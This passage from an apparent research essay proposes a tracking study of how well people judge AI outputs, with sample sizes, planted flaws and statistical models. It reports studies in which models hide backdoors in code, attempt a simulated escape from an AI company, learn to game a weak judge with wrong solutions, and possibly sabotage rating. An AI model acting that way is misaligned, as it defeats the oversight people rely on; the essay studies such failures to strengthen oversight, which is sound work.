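These experiments test one or two assistants at a time. A tracking study also needs to know how oversight changes as the gap between overseer and model grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this with AI models in both roles. In each of four games, a model called Houdini tries to defeat oversight and a model called the Guard tries to stop Houdini. Every model gets a separate Elo rating for each role, and the difference between the two players' ratings gives the Guard's chance of winning. Engels and colleagues plotted these ratings against the models' general capability, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. They expected each rating to rise in a straight line between two plateaus, one for models too weak to play and one for models that already play as well as possible.

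The slopes of these lines determine whether oversight keeps up. Suppose both players start with equal ratings and gain 200 points of general capability. If that adds 100 points to the Guard's rating and 200 to Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 36%. If the Guard is a person who doesn't improve, that chance falls to 24%.

In the debate game, where the judge is the Guard, stronger judges did better and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. When Houdini hid malicious behaviour in a program, capability helped Houdini much more than the Guard. This was only because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those from weaker models.

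Engels and colleagues also estimated how well a much stronger model could be overseen by a chain of models, in which each oversees the next, slightly stronger one. At a gap of 400 points, the best chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of finding a secret killer), 10.0% with malicious code and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picks a side at random would win half the time.

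None of this shows where people fall on the graph, because people have no Arena ratings and the ratings come from human votes. Researchers could still place people on it by having them play the Guard against a series of models without help, with a fixed assistant, and with the current assistant.

### Models standing in for people

AI judges are cheap, and researchers can keep them the same for years. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) froze a judge while the model it judged improved, which is impossible with people. The model learned to solve maths problems from the verdicts of this weaker judge. When it trained alone, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and the verdicts became less accurate. When a second player criticised each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

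But without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. A human judge might instead lose patience with a long critique or learn to distrust it.

The accuracy of AI judges is a poor guide to the accuracy of people:

| Study | People after debate | AI judges after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70.1% | 69.8%, or 78.5% when imitating particular kinds of people |
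| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% | 90.4% (GPT-5.2), 47.5% (Gemma 3 4B) |

The effects of debate don't transfer reliably from AI judges to people either. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate outperformed consultancy by 10 points with human judges and 22 points with AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate improved people's accuracy and GPT-5.2's, but lowered Gemma's from 72.3%. Experiments with AI judges can therefore help researchers choose which methods to try on people, but they can't replace human trials.

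### Whether unaided ability still matters

There are good reasons to make the assisted score the main measure of how well oversight works today. The errors that do harm are those that get past the person and the assistant working together, and testing judges without the assistant would be like testing accountants without spreadsheets. Some people would go further and say that only the assisted score matters.

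Someone has to check the assistant, and the score a judge gets with its help is weak evidence of whether people can. Suppose an assistant flags 90 out of 100 bad outputs and the judge finds 4 of the 10 it misses, so together they catch 94%. Two years later, a better assistant flags 95 and the judge finds only one in ten of those it misses. Together they now catch 95.5% on average, even though the share of the assistant's misses that the judge finds has fallen from 40% to 10%.

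The company is better off as long as the assistant keeps working that well. It could be in trouble if someone tampers with the assistant, or if the assistant and the model it checks share a blind spot, which is plausible if the same developer trained both. *Human-AI Complementarity* adds that future AI raters might deliberately sabotage the rating process. In these cases the judge is the main protection, and a judge who finds 40% of the errors the assistant misses protects the company far better than one who finds 10%. People may also lose skill by relying on AI, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested, and only testing them without AI would reveal the loss.

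Unaided scores will become less useful on the hardest tasks. If nobody can judge a 2030 model's research without help, everyone will score near chance, and the scores won't reveal any further loss of ability. Testing judges with the same old assistant each time will then be more informative, while unaided tests can continue on easier items.

People may need only a narrower skill, such as following a citation or running a test correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. A better assistant might reduce the first error rate by suggesting better checks, but the second has to be measured in people. Researchers can do this by planting mistakes in the assistant's advice and reporting judges' performance separately for correct and incorrect advice.

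## How a tracking study could be built

The study proposed here is meant to measure each year how well people judge the outputs of current AI models, and to show whether any change comes from the people or from the models.

### Judges and items

The study covers three domains: short mathematical arguments, medical advice and summaries of scientific papers. Each domain has 180 experts (mathematicians, doctors or scientists in the field) and 180 novices, who are educated adults without training in it. Each judge takes part in three yearly waves, and new recruits replace a third of the panel every year.

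In each wave, a judge evaluates 60 pairs of outputs, and both outputs in a pair respond to the same task. Half of the pairs are anchor items and half are fresh outputs from current models. The judge has to choose the better output, even if the two seem equal, and then decide whether each one is acceptable. Smaller groups of judges do the same work with a fixed AI assistant and with the current one.

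In 40 of the 60 pairs, one output is sound and the other has a serious flaw, so the choice has a correct answer. In ten pairs both outputs are sound, and in ten both are flawed. Without these 20 pairs, judges would soon learn that every pair has exactly one flawed output. The forced choice is the main measure of ability because it doesn't depend on how strict a judge is. The verdicts on acceptability show whether judges' standards are changing.

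Each domain has 150 scored anchor pairs, which are pairs with a correct answer. A judge sees only 20 of them in a wave, so nobody evaluates the same pair twice in three years. Fresh pairs are needed each year because old ones can become less informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared generations of AI models and found that many test tasks were no longer informative. Researchers should save each year's fresh pairs and reuse some later.

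If judging a pair takes eight minutes, each wave takes a judge eight hours, or about 8,600 hours across all 1,080 judges. *EuroExec* used more than 4,000 hours of expert time on only 413 questions, because evaluating six long answers to one question took about five hours. The study therefore has to use short outputs, and its results may not apply to someone checking a week of an AI agent's work.

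### The statistical model

When one output is sound and the other is flawed, the probability that the judge picks the sound one is

P = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(−(θ_j + δ_t − γ_g − b_i)))

Here θ_j is the starting ability of judge j, and δ_t is the average change in judges' ability by date t. The term γ_g is the average difficulty of spotting flaws in outputs from model generation g, and b_i is how much harder item i is than others from its generation. All four are in logits, and δ and γ are zero in the first wave. The 0.5 at the start allows for guessing.

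Suppose an average judge picks the sound output 75% of the time in the first wave. Two years later, judges have improved by 0.2 logits, but flaws in the newest models' outputs are 0.8 logits harder to spot. The average judge now succeeds on 77% of the anchor pairs and 68% of the current pairs, so a study that used only current outputs would miss the improvement.

For the verdicts on acceptability, the probability that a judge rejects an output is

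P(reject) = Φ(s × d′/2 − c)

where s is 1 for a flawed output and −1 for a sound one. Analysts give d′ and the cut-off c separate terms for the judge, the date and the model generation, so a change in standards doesn't look like a change in ability. Different comparisons then answer different questions:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Returning judges on anchors, at two dates | Have these people become better or worse at judging? |
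| New judges on anchors, at two dates | Do people now start with more or less ability? |
| The same judges on old and current outputs, in one wave | Are current models' flaws harder to spot? |
| Each year's judges on that year's outputs | Are people keeping pace with the models? |
| Experts and novices on current outputs | Does expertise still help? |
| The cut-off for the same outputs, at two dates | Have standards risen or fallen? |

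### How many judges

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 70% correct, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent judgments they need in each wave is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05²

or about 1,250. But judgments by the same person are not independent, because some people are better judges than others. If each judge makes 20 scored choices and the correlation between choices by the same judge is 0.1, the researchers have to multiply n by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. They then need about 3,600 judgments from some 180 judges. Giving each judge more work helps little. With 40 choices each, the study would still need about 153 judges.

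*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a simpler formula for comparing two AI models. If people prefer one model with probability 0.5 + δ, researchers need about 2.63/δ² judgments for a 90% chance of showing that the preference is real. With a preference of 55%, that is 1,051 judgments. Detecting a 5-point fall in the success rate between two waves with the same 90% chance takes about 1,670 independent judgments in each wave, or about three times as many in total, mainly because researchers have to estimate both waves' rates instead of comparing one rate with a fixed 50%.

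Lee found that correlation between judgments on the same prompt made almost no difference in Chatbot Arena, where prompts rarely recur. Lee did not test for correlation between judgments by the same person. In a tracking study, both judges and items recur, so researchers have to allow for both kinds of correlation.

The choice of pairs adds about as much uncertainty as the judges do. Suppose success rates on different pairs have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 150 new pairs in each wave, the choice of pairs alone gives the measured change a standard error of 1.7 points, and the judges alone give it one of 1.8. The combined standard error is 2.5 points, so within one domain the study could reliably detect a fall of 7 points but not 5. Averaging across the three domains lowers the standard error to about 1.4 points, enough to detect a fall of 4.

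Errors that affect a whole wave are worse, because recruiting more people can't reduce them. Lee calculates that if all judgments have a correlation of just 0.001 with one another, they will always provide less information than 1,051 independent judgments, however many are collected. In a tracking study, a new screen layout that typically moved everyone's success rate by 1.4 points would be enough to create that correlation.

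### Planted flaws

All these calculations assume that researchers know which outputs are flawed. Planting the flaws themselves ensures this however capable the models become, and lets them choose how harmful each flaw is. But the kind of flaw makes a large difference. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one item each, with a picture, a description of a moral situation, and an AI model's reasoning and verdict. Some of the reasoning had a planted flaw: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

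| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

People missed omissions most often, probably because there was no text to point to. Some may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. Yet omissions were the most common error in the ordinary output of six models, occurring in roughly 56–68% of the reasoning that Park and colleagues examined.

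If researchers planted equal numbers of the three kinds, these people would catch 58% of the flaws. If 60% of the flaws were omissions and the rest were split equally between the other two kinds, they would catch only 51%. This difference is larger than the fall the study is meant to detect, so the mix of flaws has to stay the same in every wave. Tone also has to stay the same, because people flagged errors in 50.4% of the reasoning with hedged wording and in 40.5% of the reasoning with confident wording.

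Editing an output may also leave traces, such as a clumsy join between sentences. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows how to control for this, although its judges were AI models. Ghafouri took correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system and made some copies with one clinical error each and others with harmless edits. The measure of ability is how much more often a judge flags the faulty copy than the original, so a judge who flags everything scores zero.

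When the AI judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and couldn't recognise errors that left the answer unchanged, such as skipping a required laboratory check. A tracking study should therefore show judges the reasoning and evidence behind an output. No judge should see both the original and the faulty copy, because comparing them would reveal the edit. Some judges see the faulty copy beside a different sound answer, and others see the original beside that same answer.

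The most serious objection to planting flaws is that they differ from natural ones. Researchers can test this by including some natural errors and reporting the results for them separately. Suppose judges catch 60% of planted flaws and 45% of natural ones in the first wave, then 55% and 35% two years later. The detection rate fell by 5 points for planted flaws and 10 points for natural ones. But natural errors are hard to collect. If a model makes a serious error in 2% of its outputs, researchers have to check about 5,000 outputs to find 100. Researchers also can't plant kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

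### Computer-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can check results that no expert could judge quickly. A recent OpenAI release is a useful test of computer checking as a source of truth. On 6 October 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

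Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean, but that none of the three withdrawn ones did. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. For example, one manuscript claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. The release therefore gave researchers code for the main results of about 250 papers and, at first, one known error, which all three withdrawn manuscripts shared. Researchers can't mark the other manuscripts without code as sound in an answer key just because nobody has withdrawn them.

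Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the written one. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines of code, which are demanding for a human judge to read.

A true theorem can also have a faulty written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the proof that people read. A judge who rejects the written argument may therefore be right even though the theorem is true. The study should ask judges whether the statement is true, or use written arguments that somebody has matched to the formal proof step by step. To get flawed items, researchers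 could change a theorem so that it becomes false and have the computer prove that it is false.

### Later outcomes

For other outputs, researchers can wait to see what happens. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026. Human judges could assess AI predictions about such experiments, and neither they nor the models could look up the answers.

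The results are certain enough, but 21 are too few to estimate anyone's ability precisely. Such items also can't serve as anchors for long, because the academics will presumably publish their results.

Waiting works only if the outcome depends on whether the output was right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI research ideas with the papers that scientists later published, but warns that a match is not evidence of quality. An idea that nobody pursued may have been good. Similarly, if people act only on the outputs they accept, nobody learns whether a rejected treatment plan would have worked, so researchers would see the judges' wrong acceptances but not their wrong rejections. Researchers can avoid this by using experiments that scientists carry out regardless of the judges' verdicts.

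### Expert consensus

Some questions can be checked only against expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a test built from researchers' preferences between AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers' preferences agreed with those of colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion.

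Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often a proposal could appear. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. They had to simulate part of this estimate, because for many pairs no other researcher had scored both proposals. The more common measure gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

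If labeling mistakes are independent, the rate at which GDPval's experts agree implies that each label is right about 87% of the time. A real fall in judges' accuracy from 75% to 70% would then show up as only 3.7 percentage points, and detecting it would take about 375 judges instead of 180.

Filtering also removes the close calls, where judges would probably fall behind first. *TASTE*'s schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which one commenter thought too little for a considered opinion. More time might improve the labels, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. *EuroExec*'s experts spent hours on each question, yet two experts' rankings of the same answers had a correlation of only 0.34. The correlation rose to 0.43 when the rankings came from a checklist that the question's author had written in advance.

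Planted flaws are therefore the best main source of truth. A study can add computer checks in mathematics and use natural errors to test whether the planted ones are realistic. Later outcomes can supplement these. Expert consensus should be a last resort because it stops being reliable once models surpass the experts.

### When flaws are frequent

Half the outputs in this design are flawed, probably far more than judges see at work. This should have little effect on the forced-choice results, but it could change the share of flawed outputs that judges reject. If the rarity of flaws at work shifted judges' cut-off for rejecting outputs by the average amount found in the visual-search experiments, a judge who rejects 80% of flawed outputs in the study would reject only 17% at work.

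The study therefore needs a separate group working under more ordinary conditions. For example, 180 judges could each review 100 single outputs, five of them flawed. That gives 900 chances to catch a flaw, enough to estimate a catch rate of around 30% to within about 3.5 points. The main panel can track ability from year to year, while this group shows how many flaws people would catch at work.

### Experts who leave and models that go out of date

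Experts are busy, and some will leave before finishing their three waves. The rotating panel replaces them, but dropout can still bias the results. If a fifth of returning judges leave, and their ability had fallen 10 points more than that of the judges who stayed, the study would underestimate the average decline by 2 points. Researchers can pay leavers to do one short final session on anchor items, and publish how much the result would change under different assumptions about those who refuse.

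A yearly study will also miss most new models. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released over about ten months. Measurements of people's ability on the anchors don't go out of date when a company replaces a model, and analysts can relate results on current outputs to the models' general capability. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs results within weeks.

Outside testers have worked at that speed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes getting access on 26 October, giving OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivering a final report on 13 November, four days before release. SecureBio found that an early version rarely refused certain dangerous requests when some safeguards were off, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Testing people takes longer than testing models, but each member of a standing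 panel could evaluate 30 pairs in about four hours if researchers had prepared the tasks and the methods for planting flaws in advance.

### What would count as falling behind

The researchers should publish their rule for deciding whether ability has changed before the first wave, or they could later choose whichever comparison suits them. With separate tests for experts and novices in three domains, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 26% if nothing had changed and the tests were independent. The main result should therefore be a single number, the share of correct choices that experts make on current models' outputs, averaged over the three domains. The kinds of flaw and their potential harm have to stay comparable from year to year. A pilot should set the difficulty so that experts start at about 75%, because a group that starts near 50% has almost no room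 to fall.

Experts are falling behind if the 95% confidence interval for the change in this share since the first wave lies entirely below zero, and the next wave gives the same result. They are keeping pace if the interval includes zero or lies above it, and excludes a fall of 5 points or more. Any other result is undecided. The undecided category matters because, as Lee argues, a study that finds no difference may have too few judgments.

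With a standard error of 1.4 points, the interval extends about 2.8 points either way. A measured fall of 4 points would count as falling behind once the next wave confirmed it, a fall of 1 point would count as keeping pace, and a fall of 2.5 points would be undecided. If experts really lost 2 points a year, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting it after two years. Since every comparison uses the first wave, unusually high scores in that wave could produce a false alarm. Averaging the first two waves would reduce that risk.

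The anchors then help to choose a remedy. If experts fall behind on current outputs but do as well as before on the anchors, they probably need more time or better tools. If they also get worse on the anchors, training or regular practice without AI would be better.
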